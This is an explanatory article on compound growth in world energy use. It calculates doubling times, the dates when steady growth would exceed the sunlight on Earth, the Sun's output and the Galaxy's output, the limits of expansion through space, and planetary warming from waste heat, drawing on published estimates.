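# Compound Growth in Energy Use and Why Constant Percentage Rates Lead to Impossible Totals

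## How large does energy use become if it grows by two percent a year?

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and energy analysts commonly describe the world's energy use as growing by one, two or three percent a year. Each year's increase is a percentage of a total that includes all the earlier increases, so the amount added keeps rising while the percentage stays the same. This growth is hard to tell apart from adding the same amount every year when it lasts only a few years, but over centuries it leads to totals that no planet could supply.

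Physicists have used that arithmetic for decades to argue that growth in energy use must end. The argument is sound, but people often think it also shows, for example, that growth will end soon or in collapse. Claims about when and how growth will end need other evidence. The arithmetic uses only the present level of energy use, a growth rate and a length of time.

### How much energy the world uses now

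The joule is the standard unit of energy. Lifting an apple one metre takes about one joule, so world totals are given in a much larger unit, the exajoule (EJ), which is a billion billion joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. A yearly energy total can therefore be expressed as a power by dividing it by the number of seconds in a year, about 31.6 million. For example, 600 EJ a year is 19 TW. For a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 2,300 watts per person, averaged over the year.

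The figure of 600 EJ comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which puts the world's total energy supply at 592.18 EJ in 2024 and 600.31 EJ in 2025. Total energy supply means all the energy that the world takes from fuels and other sources in a year, before conversion losses. After these losses, only about a third of the total does a useful job, such as moving a car or heating a room.

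The Institute puts growth in 2025 at 1.7 percent, after correcting for the extra day in 2024, a leap year. Without that correction, its totals show growth of 1.4 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that keeps its own count, reports growth of 1.3 percent, or 8 EJ, in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. The leap-year correction probably accounts for most of the difference between the Institute's 1.7 percent and the IEA's 1.3 percent.

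The levels differ by more. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's total for 2025 as 655 EJ. The Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, whereas the IEA also counts waste and solid bioenergy, such as firewood. The totals also depend on how electricity is counted. Ritchie and Rosado explain in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (2026) that the Institute used to count 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as about 250, the energy in the fossil fuel that a power plant would have burned to generate it. The Institute now counts it as 100.

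These disagreements hardly matter for growth over centuries. At two percent a year, 600 EJ becomes 655 EJ in about four and a half years, so starting from the IEA's total would make every later milestone only that much earlier. All the calculations below start from 19 TW.

### The growth formula and the doubling time

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage follows the formula

P(t) = P₀(1 + g)ᵗ

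Here P₀ is the starting level (19 TW), g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction (0.02 for two percent), t is the number of years elapsed, and P(t) is the level after t years. Each year of two percent growth multiplies the level by 1.02, so t years of growth multiply it by 1.02ᵗ.

Murphy (2020), in a textbook on energy, gives the example of 100 dollars in an account that pays two percent a year. The balance is 102 dollars after one year and 104.04 after two. The extra four cents are interest on the first year's interest, which makes the growth exponential rather than linear. After 35 years the balance is 199.99 dollars, compared with 170 if only the original deposit had earned interest.

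The formula can also be used to find the average growth rate between two known totals. The Energy Institute puts energy supply at 523.80 EJ in 2015 and 600.31 EJ in 2025. The ratio is 1.146 and its tenth root is 1.0137, so supply grew by an average of 1.4 percent a year. A constant rate is always a simplification, because actual growth varies from year to year. Supply fell by more than four percent in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, and rose by five percent in 2021. Weather also affects growth. The IEA attributes the slowdown from two percent growth in 2024 to 1.3 percent in 2025 partly to lower temperatures, which reduced the demand for cooling.

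Two percent a year is close to the long-term average. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts average growth in energy use from 1964 to 2024 at 2.14 percent a year, though *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) found that a straight line fits the data as well as an exponential curve over nearly the same period.

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity needs to double at a constant growth rate. To find it, set the growth factor equal to two, (1 + g)ᵀ = 2, and take the natural logarithm of both sides, which turns the power into a multiplication: T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2. So

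T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. For small growth rates, ln(1 + g) is very nearly g, so the doubling time T is about 0.693 / g, or 69.3 divided by the percentage rate. Rounding 69.3 up to 70 gives the rule of 70. The rounding helps because ln(1 + g) is slightly smaller than g, which makes the true doubling time slightly longer than 0.693 / g. At two percent, the rule gives 35 years and the exact formula gives 35.003. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Bartlett (1978) thought every American should learn the rule.

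The rule is less accurate at higher rates. Under the rule, a quantity growing seven percent a year doubles every ten years, so it reaches 16 times its original size in 40 years. The exact figure is 14.97 times, according to a commentary on the website Resilience.

Some papers, including *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use a continuous form of growth, P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ, where e is about 2.718 and r is the continuous growth rate. This gives the same curve as yearly compounding at rate g when r equals ln(1 + g), which is 0.0198 for two percent a year. Using 0.02 for r instead gives a multiple of 22,026 after 500 years, compared with 19,957 for yearly compounding. Published figures for what looks like the same rate can therefore differ by about ten percent over that period.

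A quantity with a constant doubling time can look small for most of its growth and then reach its limit quickly, which most people find hard to picture. Murphy illustrates this with bacteria that double every ten minutes and fill a jar at midnight, after 24 hours. The jar is half full at 11:50 p.m. and one sixty-fourth full at 11 p.m., so for the first 23 hours it would have looked empty. If the bacteria had three more jars of the same size, they would fill all four by 12:20 a.m. The same arithmetic applies to any limit on exponential growth. For energy use growing at two percent a year, making the limit four times higher delays reaching it by two doubling times, or 70 years. Making it a thousand times higher delays reaching it by ten doubling times, or 350 years.

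### Two percent over a thousand years

The table below compares exponential growth of two percent a year with linear growth that adds 0.38 TW, or two percent of today's level, every year. The two paths are identical for the first year. After ten years they are still close, at 1.22 times today's level for exponential growth and 1.20 times for linear growth.

| Years from now | Exponential, 2% a year | Energy use | Linear, 0.38 TW a year | Energy use |
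|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 TW | 1 | 19 TW |
| 100 | 7.2 times | 138 TW | 3 times | 57 TW |
| 200 | 52 times | 1,000 TW | 5 times | 95 TW |
| 300 | 380 times | 7,200 TW | 7 times | 133 TW |
| 500 | 20,000 times | 380,000 TW | 11 times | 209 TW |
| 1,000 | 400 million times | 7.6 billion TW | 21 times | 399 TW |

The yearly increases grow too. The first, 0.38 TW, amounts to 12 EJ over a year, slightly more than the energy use the Energy Institute records for Indonesia in 2025. After a century of two percent growth, the world would add about 2.8 TW a year, nearly what the United States uses now. After five centuries, it would add about 7,600 TW a year, 400 times the world's present use.

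On the linear path, energy use is still rising by 0.38 TW a year after 500 years, but the total has grown elevenfold by then, so the annual increase is less than 0.2 percent. The doubling time also lengthens, from 50 years for the first doubling to 100 for the second and 200 for the third. Linear growth would eventually pass any fixed limit, as exponential growth would, but it would take about a million years to reach the 20,000-fold increase that two percent compound growth reaches in 500.

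An ordinary chart of the two percent path is nearly useless. If the chart is 20 centimetres tall and covers 500 years, today's level sits a hundredth of a millimetre above the axis, and after 300 years the curve has risen less than four millimetres. Analysts therefore often plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiplications, so that the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives

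log P(t) = log P₀ + t × log(1 + g)

The first term is constant and the second rises by the same amount each year, so the graph is a straight line. A steeper line means a higher growth rate. A bend means the rate has changed, so the scale is useful for checking whether growth has been steady.

A logarithmic chart gives a poor sense of size. At two percent growth, the line rises by a factor of ten every 116 years, and the climb from 19 to 190 TW takes up as much space as the climb from 19,000 to 190,000 TW. *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue by Murphy published on Resilience, includes a chart of this kind for energy use in the United States since 1650, with a straight line for growth of 2.9 percent a year. That rate multiplies a quantity by about 22,000 over 350 years, but on the chart it looks like a ramp. Extending the line a little further looks harmless because each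 extra factor of ten takes up no more room than the one before.

### How much the growth rate matters

Nothing singles out two percent, and the multiples depend heavily on the choice.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 times | 145 times |
| 1.4% (average for 2015–25) | 50 years | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 times | 20,000 times |
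| 3% | 23 years | 19 times | 2.6 million times |

The growth rate applies again every year, so the effect of changing it compounds. Doubling the rate roughly squares the multiple (145 squared is about 21,000), and tripling it roughly cubes the multiple. If energy use kept growing at the slower pace of the past decade, the total after five centuries would be about a twentieth of the total at two percent growth. If supply had grown by two percent a year from 2015, it would have reached 638 EJ in 2025. The actual total was 38 EJ lower, a difference about as large as India's entire supply.

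Small errors in the rate also compound. Suppose the true rate is 2.1 percent and a forecaster assumes 2.0. After t years, the ratio of the true level to the forecast is (1.021 / 1.02)ᵗ, which grows exponentially at about a tenth of a percent a year. The true level is ten percent above the forecast after a century and 63 percent above it after 500 years. An error in the starting level stays constant in percentage terms, so a total that is nine percent too low today leads to forecasts that are nine percent too low in every later year.

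Real disagreements about the rate are larger than a tenth of a percentage point. The two growth figures for 2025 are 1.7 percent and 1.3 percent. Over five centuries, the first would raise energy use to 4,600 times today's level and the second to 640 times. No sensible forecaster would extend a single year's growth that far, but the calculation shows how sensitive the total is to the rate. Most of the sevenfold difference seems to come from whether the figure is corrected for a leap day.

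The time energy use takes to reach a given level is much less sensitive to the growth rate than the total after a given time. Solving the growth formula for time gives t = ln M / ln(1 + g), where M is the multiple in question and g is the annual growth rate, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to the rate. A 20,000-fold increase takes 995 years at one percent, 500 years at two percent and 335 years at three percent. Tripling the rate from one to three percent makes the total after 500 years 18,000 times larger, but it only cuts the time needed to reach any particular total to about a third. A figure for the world's energy use in 2525 is therefore very unreliable, but a claim that constant growth would pass some enormous level within a thousand years can still be correct if the assumed rate is far off.

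## When would steady growth exceed the sunlight on Earth, the Sun's output and the Galaxy's?

The formula for the time that growth takes to reach a given multiple can also date the moment when energy use would reach a physical ceiling, meaning a maximum rate set by nature. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs is one such ceiling, and the Sun's whole output is a far higher one. Call the ceiling C. The multiple M is then C / P₀, so

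t = ln(C / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, some 6,400 times the 19 TW that the world uses now. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 8.77 and ln(1.02) is 0.0198, so energy use growing at two percent a year would match the absorbed sunlight in 443 years. Even if people captured all of that sunlight, it could not sustain two percent growth any longer. Growth could end much sooner for reasons the formula doesn't include.

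### Murphy's calculation of 2011

In 2011, Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, when growing energy use would reach a series of ceilings. He started from 12 TW and assumed growth of 2.3 percent a year, which is lower than the long-run American rate of 2.9 percent. He chose 2.3 percent because it multiplies energy use by about ten every century, which simplifies mental arithmetic. At that rate, energy use grows about a hundredfold in 200 years and a thousandfold in 300.

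Murphy's lowest limit is the power that solar panels could supply if they covered all the land on Earth. About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere. Clouds, air and ground reflect 30 percent of it, which leaves 122,000 TW. Land makes up 28 percent of the globe, so it receives about 34,000 TW, and panels that turn 20 percent of this into electricity would supply roughly 7,000 TW. That is about 600 times Murphy's starting level, and steady growth would reach it in 275 years. Murphy asks where people would grow food if panels covered all the land.

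Murphy then drops the practical constraints one at a time. Perfectly efficient panels would supply five times as much, which adds 70 years and brings the total to 345. Covering the oceans as well adds another 55, for a total of 400. Collecting the reflected 30 percent from orbit would add only 16 more, so he doubts that it would be worth the expense. Surrounding the Sun with collectors would extend growth to 1,350 years from the start. A shell four millimetres thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would use as much material as the entire Earth. Finally, he considers doing the same for all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. A hundred billion is eleven factors of ten, so this adds 1,100 years, for a total of about 2,450.

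Nuclear fusion does not depend on sunlight, which weakens the argument for the earlier dates. A world running on fusion could in principle use more energy than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, although the waste heat would make the planet dangerously hot. Murphy argues that fusion would not avoid the later limit, because within 1,400 years any source of energy would have to produce more power than the Sun.

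Murphy calls his assumptions "deeply flawed" and says that this becomes the whole point. He doubts that energy use will keep growing at such rates, if only because the population will probably stop growing. His argument is a reductio ad absurdum, in which he assumes that growth continues and then rejects that assumption because it leads to something impossible. Most of his other assumptions, such as perfect solar panels and a shell around the Sun, are far more favorable to growth than is realistic. With more realistic ones, growth would reach the limits sooner.

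The starting level of 12 TW was also low. In a later paper, *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy put the world's energy use at 14 TW in the year 2000, so 12 TW was already out of date in 2011. Starting from 14 TW would have made each date about seven years earlier. The later paper starts from 18 TW and keeps growth at a factor of ten per century. Energy use then exceeds all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, the Sun's output in 1,300 years, and the Galaxy's output 1,100 years after that. Murphy again says that none of this is a prediction.

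### The same ceilings from today's level

The table applies the formula to a starting level of 19 TW.

| Ceiling | Power | At 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels of 20% efficiency on all land | 7,000 TW | 590 years | 300 years | 200 years |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 TW | 881 years | 443 years | 297 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | 3,080 years | 1,550 years | 1,040 years |
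| 100 billion Suns | 38 trillion trillion TW | 5,620 years | 2,830 years | 1,890 years |

Better panels would raise the figure in the top row. The other three depend only on how much light the Sun and stars give off and how much of it the Earth absorbs.

These periods are long for a person but not for a civilisation. The 1580s were 443 years ago, and the Western Roman Empire fell 1,550 years ago. In a more recent extrapolation, from *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), energy use passes the sunlight on Earth around the year 2600, the Sun's output around 4100 and the Galaxy's around 5600. Those dates imply growth of roughly 1.5 percent a year, which is between the table's columns for one and two percent.

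### Why a higher ceiling adds so little time

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth intercepts, yet at any given growth rate, energy use would take only about 3.4 times as long to reach the Sun's output as to reach the sunlight on Earth. This is because the time depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* writes the time as k / r, where r is the continuous growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present demand. The value of k is 9.1 for all the sunlight reaching the Earth and 30.6 for the whole Sun.

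As with the bacteria's extra jars, the delay depends only on how many times higher the new ceiling is. At two percent growth, a ceiling 100 times higher adds 233 years. Raising the efficiency of solar panels from 20 to 100 percent adds 81 years. Halving the world's energy use tomorrow and then resuming two percent growth would push back every date in that column by 35 years. Murphy's textbook gives the same 35-year delay for finding a second Earth.

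Errors in the assumed limit matter just as little. The Milky Way probably gives off less light than 100 billion Suns, because most stars are dimmer than ours. Estimates range from about 23 to 67 billion Suns, which would shorten the 2,830 years to the last date by 20 to 74 years.

The growth rate affects the date much more than the ceiling does. With growth of one percent a year instead of two, energy use would exceed the sunlight the Earth absorbs 438 years later. To get the same delay at two percent growth, the ceiling would have to be almost 6,000 times higher.

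Millis (2011) encountered this sensitivity in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* when he estimated how soon people would have enough energy to send a probe to another star. He found that world energy production grew by an average of 1.89 percent a year from 1980 to 2007, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. At the average rate, energy use would reach the Sun's output in the year 3652. It would do so in 2873 if growth were one standard deviation above the average, and in 21272 if growth were one standard deviation below.

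That range overstates the uncertainty, because the standard deviation describes how much growth varied from one year to the next, and years of high and low growth partly cancel out over centuries. The exact ceiling also has little effect on the date. Millis puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 21,000 TW, about an eighth of the usual figure, and so has energy use matching it in 2390. Correcting the figure would move the date to about 2500.

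Revising the growth rate made a larger difference. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used a rate of seven percent, taken from Western economies during a boom. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, updated his calculations with 2.6 percent, the average for the whole world since 1850. Energy use would reach the scale of a star's output in 2420 at von Hoerner's rate and in 3140 at the newer one.

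### Why expansion through space does not help

Expanding to other stars could not sustain growth by a constant percentage indefinitely. There are plenty of stars, but people would have to reach them ever faster, and nothing can travel faster than light.

Suppose that people spread out from the Sun in all directions at the speed of light and can use all the energy of every star as soon as they arrive. After t years they occupy a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and its volume, which is proportional to t³, grows by a fraction 3/t each year. That is six percent a year after 50 years, two percent after 150, one percent after 300 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. If stars are spread evenly, the supply of energy grows at the same rate. Expanding at a slower constant speed would give the same percentages, because the volume would still be proportional to t³. Sustaining two percent growth would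 require the frontier to keep accelerating.

The sphere at first grows faster than two percent a year, so supply initially stays ahead of demand. Mullan and Haqq-Misra put the density of stars near the Sun at about 0.14 per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). If the expansion begins when energy use equals the Sun's whole output, about 1,550 years from now, and every star is assumed to be as bright as the Sun, demand growing at two percent a year would overtake supply after about 800 years. By then people would be using the output of about nine million stars, less than a hundredth of one percent of those in the Galaxy.

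If people instead expanded only as fast as their demand required, the frontier would have to move at light speed by the time it was 150 light-years from the Sun. About 57,000 stars lie within that distance, and at two percent annual growth people would need all of them in about 2,100 years. In 1975, von Hoerner found nearly the same limit, about 50 parsecs or 160 light-years, for a population growing by two percent a year. Later writers call this limit the light cage. If people could travel at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, the cage would have a radius of 15 light-years and they would reach it about 350 years sooner.

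The last row of the table describes something that could not happen. At two percent growth, energy use would go from the output of one Sun to that of 100 billion in about 1,280 years, but light needs around 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. Mullan and Haqq-Misra conclude the same about the year 4030, their own date for using a galaxy's worth of power, and say that growth would have to slow enough to stretch the timescale at least a thousandfold. A hundred-billionfold increase over 100,000 years is growth of 0.025 percent a year.

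### The Kardashev scale

Extrapolations to the Sun and the Galaxy go back at least to 1964, when the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they use. He wanted to know which ones could send radio signals strong enough to detect from Earth. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) quotes his definitions. A Type I civilisation has technology close to the Earth's at that time and uses about 4 TW. Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 400 trillion TW. Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, 100 billion times as much as Type II.

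Kardashev assumed growth of one percent a year and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. He described these estimates as tentative. The formula above reproduces both, giving 3,240 years for Type II, which is 10¹⁴ times his starting level, and 5,790 years for Type III, which is 10²⁵ times. Growth has been faster than he assumed, averaging about two percent a year since 1965 according to *Kardashev's Conundrum*. At that rate, the times fall by roughly half, to 1,630 and 2,910 years. At either rate, the date for Type III also conflicts with the light-speed limit. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) calls a similar figure of 5,000 years "almost certainly wrong" for this reason.

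Many later writers use Type I to mean a civilisation that captures all the sunlight falling on its planet. Nielsen points out that Kardashev never said this, and that by Kardashev's definition humanity was at or near Type I in 1964. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested a threshold of 10,000 TW, which two percent growth would reach in about 316 years. Matching all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take 461 years at the same rate. Estimates of how far humanity is from Type I therefore depend on which definition the writer uses.

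Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They argue that people who use the scale to picture the future tend to assume that energy use will keep growing and that a civilisation's territory will grow with it. Neither has to be true. For example, a civilisation could spread through the solar system without using much more energy. They suspect that the expectation of endless exponential growth partly reflects the unusual decades after 1950, when Kardashev and von Hoerner were writing.

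They propose reading the scale as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilisation could harvest within a region of a given size. On this reading, Types II and III are upper bounds rather than stages a civilisation should expect to pass through. No civilisation living on starlight could quite reach the limit, because some useful energy is always lost in conversion.

The limit applies only to starlight. The paper also discusses hypothetical civilisations that feed on the mass of stars, as some black holes do when they pull in gas from a companion star. It lists one such black hole as using about 18 million times the Sun's output. At two percent growth, this would add only about 840 years.

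The paper compares the limit with ten scenarios for the next thousand years from earlier work by Haqq-Misra and others. That team combined different political, economic, social and technological conditions, discarded contradictory combinations and calculated how much energy each remaining world would use. Growth continues in four scenarios, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed and one oscillates.

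These counts depend on which conditions the team chose to combine, so they are not probabilities. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have built-in biases. For instance, all ten scenarios assume that humans have not split into new species and that the Earth still has a biosphere, which tends to rule out the most extreme uses of energy. Still, the scenarios show that humanity could have a long future without anything like steady two percent growth. Two use less energy than the world does today, and seven use between 1.3 and 33 times as much. Only one passes Sagan's threshold for Type I, using about 17,000 times as much energy as today, which works out to average growth of just under one percent a year.

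## Would waste heat make the Earth too hot first?

If the energy came from fuels or nuclear power, growth would make the Earth dangerously hot before energy use matched the sunlight the planet absorbs. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must shed into space. In a simple model, two percent annual growth causes 6°C of warming after about 320 years, more than a century before energy use would match the absorbed sunlight. Solar and wind power would cause less of this warming, or none. Today, waste heat is tiny, and greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the warming.

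### Why used energy becomes heat

Energy cannot disappear, and almost all the energy people take from fuels ends up as heat. A car engine loses most of the energy in its petrol as heat straight away. The rest moves the car, and friction with the air, the road and the brakes turns that into heat too. The light from a lamp warms the walls and furniture that absorb it. The exceptions make up a very small share of the total. For example, lifting steel to the top of a tower stores energy until someone demolishes the tower, and a radio signal aimed at space carries energy away from the Earth.

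People often use "waste heat" to mean only the two thirds of energy that machines lose before doing anything useful. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) prefers the term "anthropogenic heat flux", because the useful third also warms the planet. A world that uses 19 TW releases about 19 TW of heat, so more efficient machines reduce the heat only if they reduce total energy use.

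The Earth is surrounded by near-vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiation, mostly infrared. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is in kelvin (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15°C. Because radiation depends on the fourth power of temperature, a one percent rise in temperature, about 2.9 K, increases it by about four percent. When something adds heat, the surface warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives.

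### An energy balance for the Earth

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this law to work out how much a given amount of waste heat would warm a planet. Their equation sets the energy that reaches an average square metre of the surface equal to the energy that it radiates:

S(1 − A)/4 + εσT⁴/2 + Q = σT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. It is divided by four to give the average over the globe, because a sphere has four times the area of a disc with the same radius. A is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. ε is the fraction of the surface's infrared radiation that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere sends half of the absorbed energy back down, which is the greenhouse effect in its simplest form. Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the globe.

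Moving the atmosphere's term to the right-hand side gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴, where τ = 1 − ε/2

Without waste heat, the temperature is T₀, or 288 K. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the same equation without it removes τ and σ. Writing the warming, T − T₀, as ΔT gives Balbi and Lingam's result:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

The warming therefore depends only on how waste heat compares with absorbed sunlight, which averages 238 watts per square metre. While waste heat is small by comparison, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 K.

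### How small waste heat is today

Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, 19 TW comes to 0.037 watts per square metre. According to the formula, this warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, more than 70 times as much. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* puts the ratio at between 60 and 100.

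Warming from carbon dioxide also lasts much longer than warming from waste heat. When a tonne of coal burns, the heat it releases soon escapes to space, but the carbon dioxide stays in the air and can go on trapping heat for thousands of years.

Raising the whole world to rich countries' energy use per person would not make waste heat a serious global problem either. A blog post, *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), estimated that if everyone used as much power as Americans, the added heat would be about a third of a watt per square metre. With today's population and American energy use per person, it would be less than half that. Waste heat becomes dangerous only if growth continues long after the rest of the world has caught up with rich countries.

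Waste heat already matters locally, because people use most of their energy in a small part of the world. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 2005 averages of 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. In cities, the figure is typically 15 to 50. Chaisson cites measurements from Tokyo, where air conditioners warm the streets by about 2°C because they release both the heat they remove from offices and the heat from the electricity they use.

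### Warming at two percent growth

Two percent annual growth multiplies energy use by 100 in 233 years. Waste heat would then be 3.7 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. The table gives the warming from Balbi and Lingam's formula, assuming that energy use starts at 19 TW and that none of the energy comes from sunlight or wind.

| Warming | Waste heat per square metre | Energy use | At 1% a year | At 2% a year | At 3% a year |
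|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 K | 3.7 W | 1,900 TW | 463 years | 233 years | 156 years |
| 3 K | 10 W | 5,100 TW | 563 years | 283 years | 189 years |
| 6 K | 20 W | 10,400 TW | 634 years | 319 years | 213 years |
| 12 K | 42 W | 21,500 TW | 707 years | 355 years | 238 years |
| 42 K | 172 W | 88,000 TW | 848 years | 426 years | 286 years |
| 85 K (boiling point) | 432 W | 220,000 TW | 941 years | 473 years | 317 years |

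Almost all of the warming comes late. At two percent growth, waste heat takes more than two centuries to warm the Earth by one degree, but less than another 250 years to raise the average surface temperature to 100°C. A hotter Earth radiates heat faster, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. This slows the warming a little, but exponential growth soon outweighs the effect.

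In Murphy's well-known version of this calculation, the surface reaches boiling point in about 400 years at 2.3 percent annual growth. The formula gives about 410 years at that rate, so his estimate differs from the 473 years in the table almost entirely because he uses a different growth rate. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes energy use doubling every 30 years, also about 2.3 percent a year. In that scenario, energy use would after about 400 years match the sunlight reaching the Earth and, if none of the energy came from the Sun, warm the planet by about 50 K.

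Energy use could not reach the later ceilings if all the energy were used on Earth. If a planet the size of Earth released as much power as the Sun, its surface would have to be about 60,000 K to radiate it all away, roughly ten times as hot as the Sun's surface.

### How much warming is too much

Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The lower one, about 6 K, is for life as it now exists on Earth. Earlier work often used 12 K, at which heat stress could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Balbi and Lingam think 12 K may be too high because it ignores how species depend on one another. They cite simulations in which rapid warming of about 6 K was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, as the loss of some species led to the loss of others. They also note that a couple of past mass extinctions came with temperature changes of about 10 K.

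The higher threshold, 42 K of warming, comes from physics because a limit based on the Earth's present species may not apply to other planets or to species that might adapt. At an average surface temperature of around 330 K, a planet may enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere. Sunlight splits the vapour there and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the oceans slowly disappear. Published estimates of this temperature vary by about 10 K either way.

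Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth of around one percent a year would make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which for humanity they place around 1800, when the world used about 0.7 TW. From that level, their formula gives 6 K of warming after about 970 years and 42 K after about 1,180, so 1,000 years is a reasonable round figure. Energy use has grown faster than one percent a year since 1800, so one percent growth from today's level would reach the two thresholds sooner, in about 630 and 850 years from now.

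Another calculation in the same paper appears to contain an error. It starts with a planet at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone, the range of distances where liquid water can exist on the surface. It then adds waste heat until the planet receives as much energy as one at the hot inner edge. Balbi and Lingam find that this takes less than 1,000 years at growth of one percent or more, whatever the type of star. They also give a maximum energy use, which works out to between about 300 and 1,000 TW. But 1,000 TW is only 2 watts per square metre, which by their formula would warm the Earth by 0.6 K. Tables of habitable zones usually express sunlight as a multiple of what the Earth receives, and the calculation probably treated those multiples as watts per square metre. With the units corrected, a planet like the Earth would take about 1,400 years to reach the inner-edge level at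 one percent growth. The error does not affect the 6 K and 42 K results.

### Earlier estimates

The Soviet climatologist Budyko (1969) had already written, in *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*, that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. Reaching that level from the 4 TW that Kardashev gave for 1964 would require growth of more than five percent a year. If energy use had grown that fast since 1964, it would now be more than 90 TW.

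Budyko thought that waste heat might melt the polar ice in the fairly near future, well before it came close to the heat Earth receives from the Sun. In his model, one percent more sunlight warmed the Earth by 1.5°C, about twice as much as in Balbi and Lingam's formula. He had estimated how much radiation escapes to space from data for 260 weather stations, so his figure included the effect of changes in humidity. The climate was more sensitive still when he let the ice sheets spread as the planet cooled, and so reflect more light. A one percent drop in sunlight then cooled the Earth by 5°C.

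Von Hoerner also worried about waste heat. Mullan and Haqq-Misra recount that he took 1 K as the most warming people could allow and, at his growth rate of seven percent, expected waste heat to cause it by about 2050. According to the formula, energy use growing two percent a year from today's level would produce that much warming in about 227 years.

Chaisson published his estimate in 2008 and explained it again in the 2014 paper. He assumed that people had stopped greenhouse gases from building up, so that waste heat was the only cause of warming. Raising the surface temperature from 288 to 291 K requires about four percent more energy than the Earth gets from the Sun, an extra 4,800 TW. Reaching that from 19 TW takes eight doublings, or about 280 years at two percent growth. Warming of 10°C takes about 350 years.

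In another scenario, which he considered more realistic, the population levels off at nine billion by 2100, and energy use in rich countries grows by one percent a year. In poorer countries it grows by about five percent a year until they catch up in the middle of the 22nd century, and by one percent after that. Warming then reaches 3°C after about 320 years and 10°C after about 450. The lower growth rate delays the 3°C date by only 40 years, partly because energy use in poorer countries grows so quickly at first.

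Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, looked at a much shorter period in far more detail. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in a presentation of the same name, describe dividing up each country's use of non-renewable energy according to where people lived and adding the heat to the lowest layer of the air in a climate model. The heat averaged 0.028 watts per square metre globally in 2005, rising to 0.06 in 2040 and 0.19 in 2100, or about two percent growth a year. Neither the 2005 level nor the 2040 level caused detectable warming on the scale of a continent. One scenario for 2100 did, with warming of 0.4 to 0.9°C in some regions.

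Chaisson says that models like Flanner's have "generally confirmed" his estimates. These models support his physics, but they stop in 2100 and cannot test whether growth will continue for 280 years. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with Flanner's results. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre over the United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, while Flanner's climate model gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

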